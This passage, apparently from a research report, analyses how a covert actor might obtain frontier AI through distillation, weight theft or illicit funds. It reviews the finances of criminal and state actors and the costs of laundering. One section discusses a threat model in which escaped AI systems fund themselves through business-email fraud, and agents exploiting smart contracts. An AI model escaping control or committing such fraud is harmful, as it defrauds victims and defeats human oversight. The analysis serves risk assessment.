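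These claims call for caution, partly because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and cites distillation as an argument for the export controls it supports. Internazionale reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures. It also relays a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

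The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek also conflict. They list GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But those three models came out in August or September 2025, months after DeepSeek released V3 and R1. The agencies may mean later versions of V3. If so, this part of their evidence does not support their claim that the original V3's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

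### What distillation saves

The answers themselves are cheap. Suppose an average exchange is 2,000 tokens long and a million tokens cost $10, though both figures are guesses. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February announcement would then cost $320,000, and Alibaba's 151 million about $3 million. Coding sessions can be far longer, so the cost could be ten times higher. Even then, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cost less than 2 percent of the $141 million that Denain and Wu report for its research computing over about a year.

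The comparison also shows that distillation still leaves a developer with large costs. MiniMax spent that $141 million in the same year that, according to the agencies, it began copying from American models. Anthropic writes that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The copier also needs a reasonably good model to start with, which it must train or download. A model trained on a stronger model's answers usually improves most on the kinds of question the copier asked, so it may match the stronger model at coding but be much worse at something else.

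Another disadvantage of distillation for a covert actor is that the stronger model's owner can see it happening. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. It also found DeepSeek's first campaign, which was fairly small at 150,000 exchanges. Outsiders can't tell how many other campaigns Anthropic missed, and according to Tom's Hardware some developers buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which the model's owner can hardly detect. Even so, a programme that depends on secrecy takes a real risk by sending a frontier company millions of suspicious questions.

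### Stealing the weights

Theft is the only route that gives an outsider a frontier model unchanged. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual way to describe the attackers. It sorts hacking and spying operations into five levels of operational capacity (OC), each with a typical team and a maximum budget for one operation.

| Level | Typical attacker | Team and time | Budget up to |
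|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur hacker | 1 person, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker choosing easy targets | 1 person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, well-funded terrorist group, industrial spy or insider | 10 people, several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable states, on a top-priority target | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

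The budgets describe attackers, not the price of a frontier model. An operation at any level may fail, and the figures leave out what the attacker has already built. RAND notes that a state that maintains its own tools and networks pays far less for one more attack than a newcomer would pay for its first. An insider already has access and may need hardly any money, but RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar effort to defending against the other attackers in that category.

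Even so, training costs far more. The hardware for the larger run in the previous section costs $8.1 billion, about 800 times the OC4 budget. Renting the hardware for that run would cost just under $1 billion, and only a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states would cost anywhere near that much.

RAND defines five security levels, each meant to stop the corresponding level of attacker. Public assessments of how well companies do are scarce, and they don't grade individual companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the scale from weights to research secrets, think that most frontier developers may already take the measures needed at the two lowest levels and could begin on the third now. The top two would change how a company works and might need government help. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, concludes that AI data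 centres are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. Most likely, companies can stop amateurs and opportunists, may or may not stop a skilled criminal group or an insider, and could not count on stopping a leading intelligence service.

RAND counts one known leak, or arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, both of which leaked after the developer had shared them with selected outsiders. Hackers may also have stolen models without the public learning of it, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

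Frontier weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and a company has some chance of noticing such a large transfer. RAND names only two other things that a thief who has the weights would need, the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, is harder to protect than the weights. A three-terabyte model would fit on five H100 servers, which cost about $2 million installed.

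If open-weight models are six to eight months behind the frontier, stealing a frontier model gives the thief a head start of that length over someone who downloads an open one. After that, a similar model is available for free. Those months could matter a great deal to a state in a crisis or a group planning one large attack. The head start would be longer if the thief took a model that its developer had judged too dangerous to release.

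### Having a model and developing one

None of the three routes enables the actor to make the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish stolen weights from stolen insights, meaning the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. A thief can use stolen weights at once but has only a copy of one model, whereas stolen insights provide no model but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

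Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and did much to make language models usable. An actor that had stolen the method before its publication would have gained an advantage in each later generation. It might not have needed to break in, because some of the most valuable insights are short enough to leak in a phone call or at a party. But an actor without the chips, data and engineers to use a training method would gain little from it, except perhaps by selling it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, which many people regard as the prime example of a thrifty follower, had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

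Whether the second premise is true therefore depends on what the actor wants. It is false if the actor wants to misuse existing AI abilities for fraud, hacking or propaganda, because the actor can download a model and run it for $44 an hour. Banks and customs officers are unlikely to notice sums of that size.

An actor content to stay six to eight months behind the leading models can keep downloading open models for as long as others publish them. In a narrow field, further training and some distillation might bring it closer at modest cost. But if it wants to keep pace by its own efforts, its research and staff costs would be like those of MiniMax and Z.ai, roughly $200 million a year or more. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form here, since copying makes following cheaper but still expensive.

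Money and computing power do limit an actor that wants to lead in AI, because nobody can copy a model that does not exist yet. An actor that stole the leading company's model could match that company for a few months, but would then need billions of dollars' worth of chips to keep up.

The main objection to this conclusion is that a stolen model might do much of the research itself, as Scher expects future AI systems to do. The thief would then need far fewer scientists, but would still need chips to run enough copies of the model to replace a research staff and to carry out the experiments those copies proposed. A small cluster running a stolen model could make a lot of progress if progress depends mostly on good ideas, but OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments suggests that it depends heavily on experiments too.

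## Where a covert actor could find the money

A covert programme could cost anything from $44 an hour to run a downloaded model to more than $8 billion for the hardware of a frontier training run. Several outlawed or secretive groups have held sums within that range, which counts against the argument's third premise, that a covert actor cannot raise the money unnoticed. But much of that money was never available for a long technical project.

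### Revenue, wealth and free money

Reports on rich criminals often confuse three amounts. Annual revenue is everything the actor takes in during a year, before expenses. Accumulated wealth is what the actor owns at a given moment, including land and businesses that may be hard to sell. Free money, the only one of the three available for buying chips, is what the actor can spend on a new project after paying for everything it already does.

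A group's revenue can be far larger than the amount it is free to spend. Suppose a gang takes in $500 million a year and spends $450 million on suppliers, wages, bribes and its leaders' lifestyles. With $50 million left each year, it would need more than three years to save the $162 million that a cluster for a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs.

Totals for whole criminal markets are even less useful. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that crime brought in $2.1 trillion worldwide in 2009, but this money was spread among a great many people, most of whom had no way to pool it.

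### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is probably the best-documented case of a private group paying for a secret weapons programme. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) reports Japanese government estimates that the cult's assets exceeded 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion. Members who renounced the world gave the cult everything they owned. It also ran shops and restaurants, sold religious training and extorted money.

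Much of this wealth was in property and other non-cash assets. The Japanese government listed 16 properties in 11 prefectures, a large helicopter, boats and gold. Police reportedly found $7 million in cash and ten kilograms of gold in one building.

Aum's trade figures are also a poor guide to what it could afford to lose on a weapons programme. The subcommittee's staff cited Japanese press reports that the cult paid foreign companies more than $400 million over three years. About $300 million of that went from its computer business to a Taiwanese supplier for computers and parts, and a retailer gets most of such spending back from its customers. But the business did make large purchases of computer equipment look normal.

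For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former leaders of the cult about its weapons programmes. They cite a UN estimate that the main sarin factory and its contents cost $30 million, about 3 percent of the cult's estimated wealth. The factory eventually employed about 100 members but never produced sarin. The cult had problems that more money would not have solved. One of its senior scientists blamed poor project management, and Danzig and colleagues also found that secrecy kept the cult from using many of its members' skills.

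Aum's failed 1990 election campaign cost about $7 million, which Danzig and colleagues describe as a serious short-term threat to the cult's finances. Aum was much smaller then, with about 4,000 followers, so the episode does not show what it could afford in 1995.

Consumer prices in the United States have roughly doubled since then, so the factory would cost perhaps $65 million today. That sum would buy the hardware for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, but not for one of 10²⁵.

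### Islamic State

Islamic State had far more income. *Caliphate in Decline* (2017), which the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation (ICSR) wrote with the accounting firm EY, puts the group's revenue at up to $1.9 billion in 2014 and no more than $870 million in 2016. The US Treasury estimated about $1 billion for 2015, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. ICSR based its estimates on public information about the group's core territory in Syria and Iraq, and warned that nobody could say exactly how much money the group had.

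Islamic State's money came mainly from taxes and fees, from oil, and from looting, confiscations and fines. ICSR found no hard evidence that foreign donations were still significant. Some of this income could not recur, because a group can seize a town's property only once. King's College London describes an economic model that relied on constant expansion to bring in new people to fine and new assets to seize. ICSR reports that by November 2016 the group had lost 62 percent of its peak territory in Iraq and 30 percent in Syria.

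Islamic State also had to fight a war and govern millions of people, so only a small part of its income must have been left for anything else. The income was not hidden either, since it came from territory where the group's enemies could attack oil facilities and transport routes. A covert programme could hardly raise money this way without giving up the secrecy it needs.

### The customers of A.Q. Khan

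The Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan sold uranium-enrichment equipment to several states. His customers paid much less than Islamic State took in, but for a single technical purpose. The Washington Times (2004) reports that in about 1995 Iran paid Khan and his associate Buhary Syed Abu Tahir around $3 million in cash for two containers of centrifuge parts. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* values Libya's much larger 1997 deal at $100 million, and American officials gave the Los Angeles Times (2004) about the same estimate for what Libya had paid.

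Those officials said one more large shipment would have given Libya everything it needed to begin building bombs soon. They were presenting Libya's disarmament as a success, so they had some reason to stress how close Libya had come. Still, the purchases had gone on for years before Libya gave up the programme in 2003.

The $100 million Libya spent is worth about $200 million today, roughly what MiniMax or Z.ai spends in a year on research computing and staff. Libya had oil income, so it did not have to steal the money or explain it to a bank at home. The case is good evidence that a modest state can spend this much on a secret project, but we can infer little from it about what a criminal group could do.

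### North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea is the clearest example of a secretive actor with billions of dollars in illicit income. The figures for this income come mainly from Chainalysis and TRM Labs, companies that trace cryptocurrency on blockchains, the public records of its transactions. They attribute a theft by following the stolen coins and comparing the attackers' methods with those of earlier thefts.

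The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Chainalysis' earlier annual reports. Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* (2025) gives the 2025 total and its 51 percent increase over the year before, which implies the 2024 figure. TRM Labs' count for the first half of 2026 appears in a July 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9, and its later count appears in its own *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*.

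| Period | Stolen | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.7 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2023 | $660 million, revised from about $1 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | Chainalysis |
| First half of 2026 | $643 million | TRM Labs |
| 2026, including the Binance theft | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |

Most of the 2026 total comes from a single theft. In late October, hackers took $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in about 20 minutes. The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* say the group may have only a dozen or so members. North Korea denies responsibility. iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto* (2026) reports that Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, called the accusation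 absurd.

TRM Labs puts the running total at $12.8 billion since 2017. In The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say*, the researcher Michael Barnhart gives a minimum of about $13.5 billion. His figure matches the sum of Binance, a September theft of $387 million and the $6.75 billion that Chainalysis had counted by the end of 2025. Chainalysis' total probably includes thefts from before 2022, because the yearly figures for 2022 to 2025 add up to only $5.7 billion, although The Record says that the total covers only the period since 2022.

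This income is very uneven. Without Binance, the 2026 total would be about $1 billion, less than in 2024. iProUP reports that five thefts account for about $9.1 billion of TRM Labs' total since 2017. Someone planning a programme that needs $200 million a year could draw on savings from a good year, but could not count on another good year.

The thieves also cannot spend everything they take. The Straits Times puts the frozen part of the Binance money at roughly $2.8 billion, which leaves about $3.6 billion before laundering costs.

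### What the thefts already pay for

The remaining money is also needed for other purposes. In 2024 the UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea reported one government's estimate that cybercrime paid for about 40 percent of the country's weapons of mass destruction programmes. The panel was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks that took place between 2017 and 2023 and were worth about $3 billion. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate.

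Eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue monitoring sanctions on North Korea. In October 2025 it estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $1.19 billion in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The 2024 thefts equalled about a third of the country's foreign-currency income that year. After the Binance theft, the Straits Times wrote that revenue from the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor could be funding nearly half of the country's banned weapons programmes, but it didn't explain the calculation.

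If cybercrime brought in about $1 billion a year and covered 40 percent of the cost of the country's nuclear and missile programmes, those programmes would cost around $2.5 billion a year, though this is a rough calculation from weak figures. At $8.1 billion, the hardware for a frontier run would cost about as much as three years of that work.

It would also take more than a quarter of North Korea's annual economic output. The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026) puts the Binance theft at 22 percent of the country's gross domestic product in 2025, which implies an economy of about $29 billion.

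North Korea has also earned $22 billion since 2022 from supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, according to an estimate cited in The Korea Times. The thefts in the table add up to about $13 billion over the same years, before subtracting laundering costs and frozen funds, so it is hard to accept the claim in The Straits Times that cryptocurrency now dwarfs the Russian relationship.

If the government put AI ahead of missiles, it could easily afford the $162 million cluster. The Binance money alone might pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, at ordinary prices. Reaching the frontier would require the government to give up much of what it now buys with stolen money, or to steal repeatedly on the scale of 2026.

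### The Prince Group fortune

The largest fortune among these cases belongs, according to American prosecutors, to Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. In October 2025 they charged him with running compounds where captive workers defrauded people around the world through fake investments. They also filed a civil action to take 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. The Justice Department called it the largest forfeiture action in its history. Prince Group denies wrongdoing.

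The coins' $15 billion value is nearly twice the price of the frontier cluster, but most of it came from the rise in bitcoin's price. The analysis firm Elliptic linked the coins to bitcoin that had left a mining business called LuBian in December 2020, when it was worth about $3.5 billion. The coins are therefore weaker evidence that criminals can own enough money for such a cluster than their later value suggests.

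It is also unclear whether Chen could have spent the coins. They lay almost untouched for years after leaving LuBian, in what the firm Arkham had earlier described as a theft. If a thief had the keys, Chen no longer controlled the coins. The prosecutors say that Chen personally kept the keys, but when they announced the case they did not explain how the government had obtained the coins.

According to the indictment, one alleged participant boasted that the group had earned more than $30 million a day in 2018 from fraud and related crimes, which would be about $11 billion a year. The boast is poor evidence of revenue, and the compounds had to pay managers, recruiters and protectors out of whatever they took. The case does show that a criminal business can accumulate billions before the authorities act, but not how much of that money its owner could have moved into a long, expensive project.

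### Money raised lawfully

An actor with a good enough reputation can raise money from investors instead of stealing it. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Within three months the company had raised $1 billion, and Reuters reported that it had about ten employees. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that it had raised another $2 billion. The company had announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in mid-2025, months before it released a product.

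Investors gave both companies billions to spend on research that outsiders could not see, though nothing suggests that either hides an illegitimate purpose. The $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence raised would pay for a 10²⁶ run on purchased hardware with more than $1 billion to spare. A private company does not normally have to tell the public what it is training, although AI laws such as California's now require some disclosure from the largest developers.

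The premise about illicit funds largely doesn't apply to this route. Anti-money-laundering checks mainly concern where money comes from, and a venture fund or pension fund can truthfully disclose its sources. Payments to chip suppliers and cloud companies are also normal for an AI company. If the founders lie about what they are building, they may be defrauding their investors, but the evidence is in the company's laboratory and internal messages, so a bank would have no reason to notice.

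Investors do not give billions to unknown founders. Sutskever and Murati could raise so much because they were already famous in the field, and fame attracts attention from journalists, competitors and governments. Large investors also often want reports or a seat on the board. An unknown group with a secret aim would have to recruit somebody of similar standing or raise less. But it wouldn't need billions for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold. Renting the computing power for such a run costs about $19 million, or perhaps ten times that with experiments. Many start-ups with much less famous founders have raised tens of millions.

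A private patron could ask fewer questions, but may not give all the money promised. When OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, its backers announced commitments of $1 billion. The company later said it had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. A covert programme that depends on one wealthy supporter runs the same risk, since the supporter can lose interest or run out of money.

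Illicit money can also enter AI through an ordinary investment. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. At the trial of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, prosecutors argued that he had spent customers' deposits on such investments. The shares carried no votes, so they gave FTX no control over Anthropic's work. To direct a secret project, an investor would need influence over the company's staff as well as a stake in it.

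States have the easiest access to lawful money. The United States published a single total, $71.7 billion, for its National Intelligence Program in the 2023 budget year, and kept nearly all the details secret. The $8.1 billion frontier cluster would be about 11 percent of that. During the Second World War, the American government spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, under vague budget headings that hid its purpose from most members of Congress. A large state would have no serious difficulty paying for a secret AI programme. A small state may be able to hide the spending equally well, but it has less to spend.

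### AI systems that earn or steal money

An AI system might also raise money itself, either for the people who control it or, if it had escaped their control, for its own upkeep. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, examined the second possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). It estimated that uncontrolled AI systems would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 percent of the market for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment.

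That estimate is high compared with reported crime. The FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in losses from such fraud in 2024, and 5 percent of this is $140 million. Many victims don't report the fraud, so actual losses are higher, but new fraudsters would have to compete with existing ones and get past better defences.

Sixteen H100s, which can run a trillion-parameter model, rent for about $385,000 a year, so an AI system that earned even the lower figure of $140 million could rent more than 360 such sets for a year. It still could not come close to buying a frontier cluster, and it would need somebody willing to rent it the chips.

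Measured results have been much more modest. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Newer models did better in a second trial. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic tested AI agents on 2,849 recently published smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In a simulation, the agents found two previously unknown flaws from which they could have taken $3,694. The search cost $3,476 using OpenAI's GPT-5, and the $218 profit would have paid for about five hours on those sixteen chips.

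In the same study, agents also took $4.6 million in simulated attacks on contracts that real thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. This is better evidence of the agents' skill than of how much they could earn, because the researchers already knew that those contracts had flaws. The models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, so neither result is an upper limit.

AI already seems to help human thieves. An investigator at TRM Labs told The Straits Times that TraderTraitor's new techniques suggested the group had used AI heavily in its recent hacks. If so, a covert actor may be able to use a cheap model to steal the money for an expensive one. Outsiders cannot tell how much AI contributed to the Binance theft, since the group had already stolen $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

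### The purses compared

The table below divides each sum by the cost of buying enough H100s to finish one training run in 90 days. Scaling the earlier worked example gives a hardware cost of $16 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, $162 million for 10²⁵ and $1.6 billion for 10²⁶. A value above 1 means the sum would cover the hardware at ordinary prices, excluding the costs of laundering, any illicit markup, experiments and staff. The sums are not adjusted for inflation.

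Nearly all of these sums would cover the lowest yardstick many times over, and most would cover the middle one. At 10²⁶, whether a sum is enough depends on whether the money was really free to spend, which is doubtful for Islamic State's revenue and the Prince Group bitcoin. Only the bitcoin would cover the $8.1 billion cost of a frontier run, and the American government now holds it.

| Purse | Kind of money | Amount | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
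|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin factory | Spent on one project | $30 million | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Libya's payments to the Khan network | Spent on one project | $100 million | 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Aum Shinrikyo's assets, 1995 | Wealth, much of it property | $1 billion | 62 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Islamic State, 2014 | Annual revenue, upper estimate | $1.9 billion | 117 | 12 | 1.2 |
| North Korea's thefts, 2025 | Annual revenue before laundering | $2.02 billion | 125 | 12 | 1.2 |
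| Safe Superintelligence, to April 2025 | Lawful investment | $3 billion | 185 | 19 | 1.9 |
| Binance theft, less frozen funds | One theft before laundering | $3.6 billion | 222 | 22 | 2.2 |
| Prince Group bitcoin, October 2025 | Wealth, now in government hands | $15 billion | 926 | 93 | 9 |

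## What laundering costs: fees, frozen funds and delay

Several of the sums in the table above came from crime, and their owners could not have spent all of it on chips. Laundering has four drawbacks. The launderer takes a fee. Authorities or companies may freeze or seize part of the money. The process takes time, during which the money may lose value. Each extra person and payment also raises the chance of exposure. The argument's fourth premise, that laundering loses or exposes much of the money, depends on how large these losses and risks are in practice.

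### The three stages

The usual account divides laundering into three stages. In placement, illicit money enters the financial system, as when a drug gang deposits cash in a bank. In layering, a series of transfers makes the money's origin hard to trace. In integration, the money returns to its owner looking like lawful wealth, such as business income or property.

Stolen cryptocurrency is already electronic, so placement mostly means moving the coins from the thief's own address to a service willing to handle them. Layering means exchanging them for other coins and moving the money between blockchains. Integration means selling the coins for ordinary currency. *Track and Trace* (2025), a paper on following transfers between blockchains, calls this third stage aggregation because the scattered money comes together again.

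Unlike banknotes, the coins leave a public trail. The trail shows addresses but not names, so investigators may be able to follow a coin for years without knowing who holds it. The risk for the thief comes when the coin reaches a company that knows its customers and can block the sale.

Some buyers can skip integration. According to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, international monitors found that North Korean officials used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and copper. A stablecoin is a crypto token pegged to a currency, and its issuer can often freeze it. If a chip seller accepted stablecoins, the buyer would not need a bank.

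### What launderers charge

Published fees range from 0.5 percent to more than 20 percent. The Center for Immigration Studies, an advocacy group, describes a 2019 plea agreement in which a launderer admitted handling about $48 million in drug cash. According to the government, the commission was 0.5 percent, or about $240,000. Christopher Urben, a former US Drug Enforcement Administration supervisor who led a team working on Chinese laundering networks from 2018, told Congress that these networks charged drug cartels only 1 to 2 percent, delivered the money immediately and could guarantee payment (Urben 2023). US Immigration and Customs Enforcement cites a 2022 Treasury example with a commission of 2 percent.

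These fees are low because Chinese buyers of dollars pay most of the cost. China limits how much foreign currency its citizens can buy, and those who want to get around the limit pay brokers a fee of up to 10 percent for dollars. The broker collects cash from the cartel and sells it to these buyers. If the cartel pays 2 percent and the buyer pays 10, the broker earns 12 cents on each dollar, only two of them from the cartel. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the same explanation for the low fees. An actor whose money is not in dollars, or is not where these buyers want it, may have to pay much more.

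The high fees come from fraud and blackmail cases. In one case Treasury describes, five people in the United States collected payments from victims of sexual blackmail, kept about 20 percent and sent the rest to a middleman in Nigeria, who took a further share. In another, a Maryland man who received money from fraud victims usually kept 20 percent or more. These fees were probably high largely because the launderers handled many small payments through accounts that victims could identify in a complaint.

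The best evidence on the price of laundering stolen cryptocurrency is a Chainalysis study that Asia Times republished. Some Chinese-language services openly sell coins from hacks and scams, sometimes at 10 to 20 percent below the market rate to compensate buyers for the risk of prosecution or seizure. This discount is a more realistic guide to a thief's costs than the cartels' 1 or 2 percent.

Before Chinese networks took over much of the business, many cartels used the black market peso exchange, in which brokers bought goods with drug dollars and sold them in Latin America. Global Relay's *The new money laundering network fuelling the fentanyl crisis* reports that cartels could wait weeks for the clean cash. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* (2026) cites Treasury findings that the newer networks are cheaper and more reliable, and that some pay the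 client even if police seize the money. Those networks' fees therefore cover the risk of seizure.

Nearly all these fee figures come from launderers who were caught, or from advertisements. Nobody knows what the most careful launderers charge, and they may well charge more.

### How much the professional networks handle

A covert programme might need to move hundreds of millions of dollars, so a launderer's capacity matters as well as its price. The main figures come from Chainalysis and TRM Labs, which both published estimates for 2025 in January 2026. Their estimates differ widely.

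Chainalysis counted $16.1 billion flowing into Chinese-language laundering networks during the year, about $44 million a day and about a fifth of the $82 billion in crypto laundering it identified worldwide. *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* puts the volume handled by Chinese-language escrow and laundering networks at more than $100 billion. The Daily Hodl (2026) quotes TRM Labs' more exact figures of $123 million in 2020 and over $103 billion in 2025.

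The two companies count different things. Chainalysis works out which crypto wallets belong to laundering services and adds up the money they receive. It found about 1,800 active wallets in 2025. Chainalysis leaves out guarantee platforms, the online marketplaces where launderers advertise and customers' payments sit in escrow until the job is done, but TRM Labs includes escrow services. Money that passes through two services may also appear twice in such totals. A Senate Banking Committee document cites both companies and states that TRM Labs "similarly found" its figure, although that figure is more than six times Chainalysis's.

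Both companies sell blockchain tracing to governments and businesses, so they profit when customers believe that crypto crime is large and that tracing works. The Chainalysis study ends by recommending cooperation between the authorities and private tracing firms. Anyone can check the transfers, but not the companies' judgement about which wallets belong to criminals. A Chainalysis spokesperson declined to detail the company's methodology (AML Intelligence, 2026). Chainalysis calls its figure a lower bound, which is plausible because it can count only the services it has found.

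### The Bybit theft

The best-documented attempt to launder a sum on the scale of an AI programme followed the theft from Bybit, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, on 21 February 2025. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) reports that North Korean hackers tampered with an outside company's software, so that Bybit's staff approved a transfer that looked routine. The hackers took nearly $1.5 billion. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, put the loss at $1.4 billion, and the list of stolen tokens in *RiskTagger* (2025), a paper on software for labelling laundering transactions, adds up to about that much. About three quarters of the value was in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

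CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* cites an estimate that the thieves laundered at least $160 million within 48 hours. By 4 March, eleven days after the theft, they had turned 83 percent of the stolen ether into bitcoin and spread it over 6,954 wallets, according to Zhou's figures in ForkLog. *LOCARD* (2026), a paper on automated blockchain tracing, provides some independent support for this timing, as it found a surge in exchanges of ether for bitcoin between 1 and 3 March.

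But the thieves had only swapped one traceable currency for another. Selling the coins for money that most suppliers accept takes longer. Chainalysis finds that North Korean laundering takes roughly 45 days from layering to integration, according to Payment Expert's *North Korea-linked hackers stole $2bn in crypto in 2025* (2025).

Zhou published a second breakdown on 21 April, which ForkLog also reported. He used "gone dark" to mean that investigators had lost track of the coins.

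| Stolen funds | 4 March 2025 | 21 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Still traceable | 77% | 68.57% |
| Gone dark | 20% | 27.59% |
| Frozen | 3% | 3.84% |

Of Zhou's $1.4 billion total, investigators had frozen about $54 million after two months and lost track of about $386 million. They could still trace the other $960 million, but the thieves controlled it. Tracing helps only if the coins reach a company that is willing and able to stop them. Over those seven weeks, the frozen share rose by less than one percentage point. Zhou's company was the victim and wanted exchanges to help recover the money, so he had some reason to stress how much remained traceable.

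### How much the authorities freeze

The nearly 4 percent frozen after Bybit may not be typical. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze well under 1 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2 percent. That is a global average for all kinds of crime, including many small cases that nobody investigated. A record theft from a large exchange gets immediate attention from tracing firms and police.

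Thieves can also lose nearly everything they steal. In March 2024, people whom MSMT identifies as probable North Korean IT workers stole $62.5 million from Munchables, a blockchain game. They cashed out only $6,220. The fast services for moving the coins off the game's blockchain accepted at most 3 ether (about $10,800) at a time, and the blockchain itself imposed a 14-day wait on withdrawals. The thieves returned the money the next day. MSMT thinks they were better at programming than at laundering, so a group of good AI engineers with stolen money might also struggle to launder it.

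### The chance of exposure

For a programme that depends on secrecy, exposure could do more damage than the fee and the frozen funds together. Laundering brings in brokers, couriers and account holders, any of whom may talk to the police to shorten a prison sentence. Those sentences can be long; in August 2026, the DEA announced one of 15 years for a launderer of drug money (DEA, 2026).

Banks notice a good deal of this activity. According to Treasury's assessment, American financial institutions filed over 137,000 reports linked to suspected Chinese laundering networks between 2020 and 2024, covering $312 billion in suspicious activity. Action may come late, however. In 2022 Da Ying Sze admitted coordinating a conspiracy that had already laundered $653 million, using shell companies and bribed bank employees. That was enough to buy the $162 million cluster for a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times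 over. The case contributed to more than $3 billion in penalties against TD Bank.

A launderer does not need to know what the money is for, so arresting one may reveal the client's crime without revealing an AI programme. The programme is more likely to be exposed if the client buys chips with coins that investigators are still tracking, because they can then trace the payment to the seller. North Korea can tolerate public blame for a theft better than a private group can, since the group's members can be arrested.

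### The usable share

The first two costs combine in a simple formula:

usable money = gross × (1 − share frozen) × (1 − fee)

The fee applies only to what remains after the freeze. If several launderers each take a cut, the last term repeats for each one, so two fees of 20 percent leave 64 percent of the unfrozen money. The table applies the formula to a $1.5 billion theft, using the cartels' 2 percent fee and the low and high ends of the discount on stolen coins. The first row uses the share frozen after the Bybit theft, and the second assumes, for illustration, that half the money is frozen. The last row is a pessimistic case in which the thief can spend only the share of the Bybit money that had become untraceable by April.

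| Share lost before the fee | 2% fee | 10% fee | 20% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (frozen after Bybit) | $1.41 billion | $1.30 billion | $1.15 billion |
| 50% (assumed) | $735 million | $675 million | $600 million |
| 72% (everything except dark coins) | $406 million | $372 million | $331 million |

The thief can therefore use between 22 and 94 percent of the stolen $1.5 billion. Even 22 percent would pay for the $162 million cluster twice at ordinary prices. A 10²⁶ run needs a $1.6 billion cluster, which even the full $1.5 billion would not cover. Laundering a theft of this size costs a lot, but it does not change which of these clusters the thief can afford.

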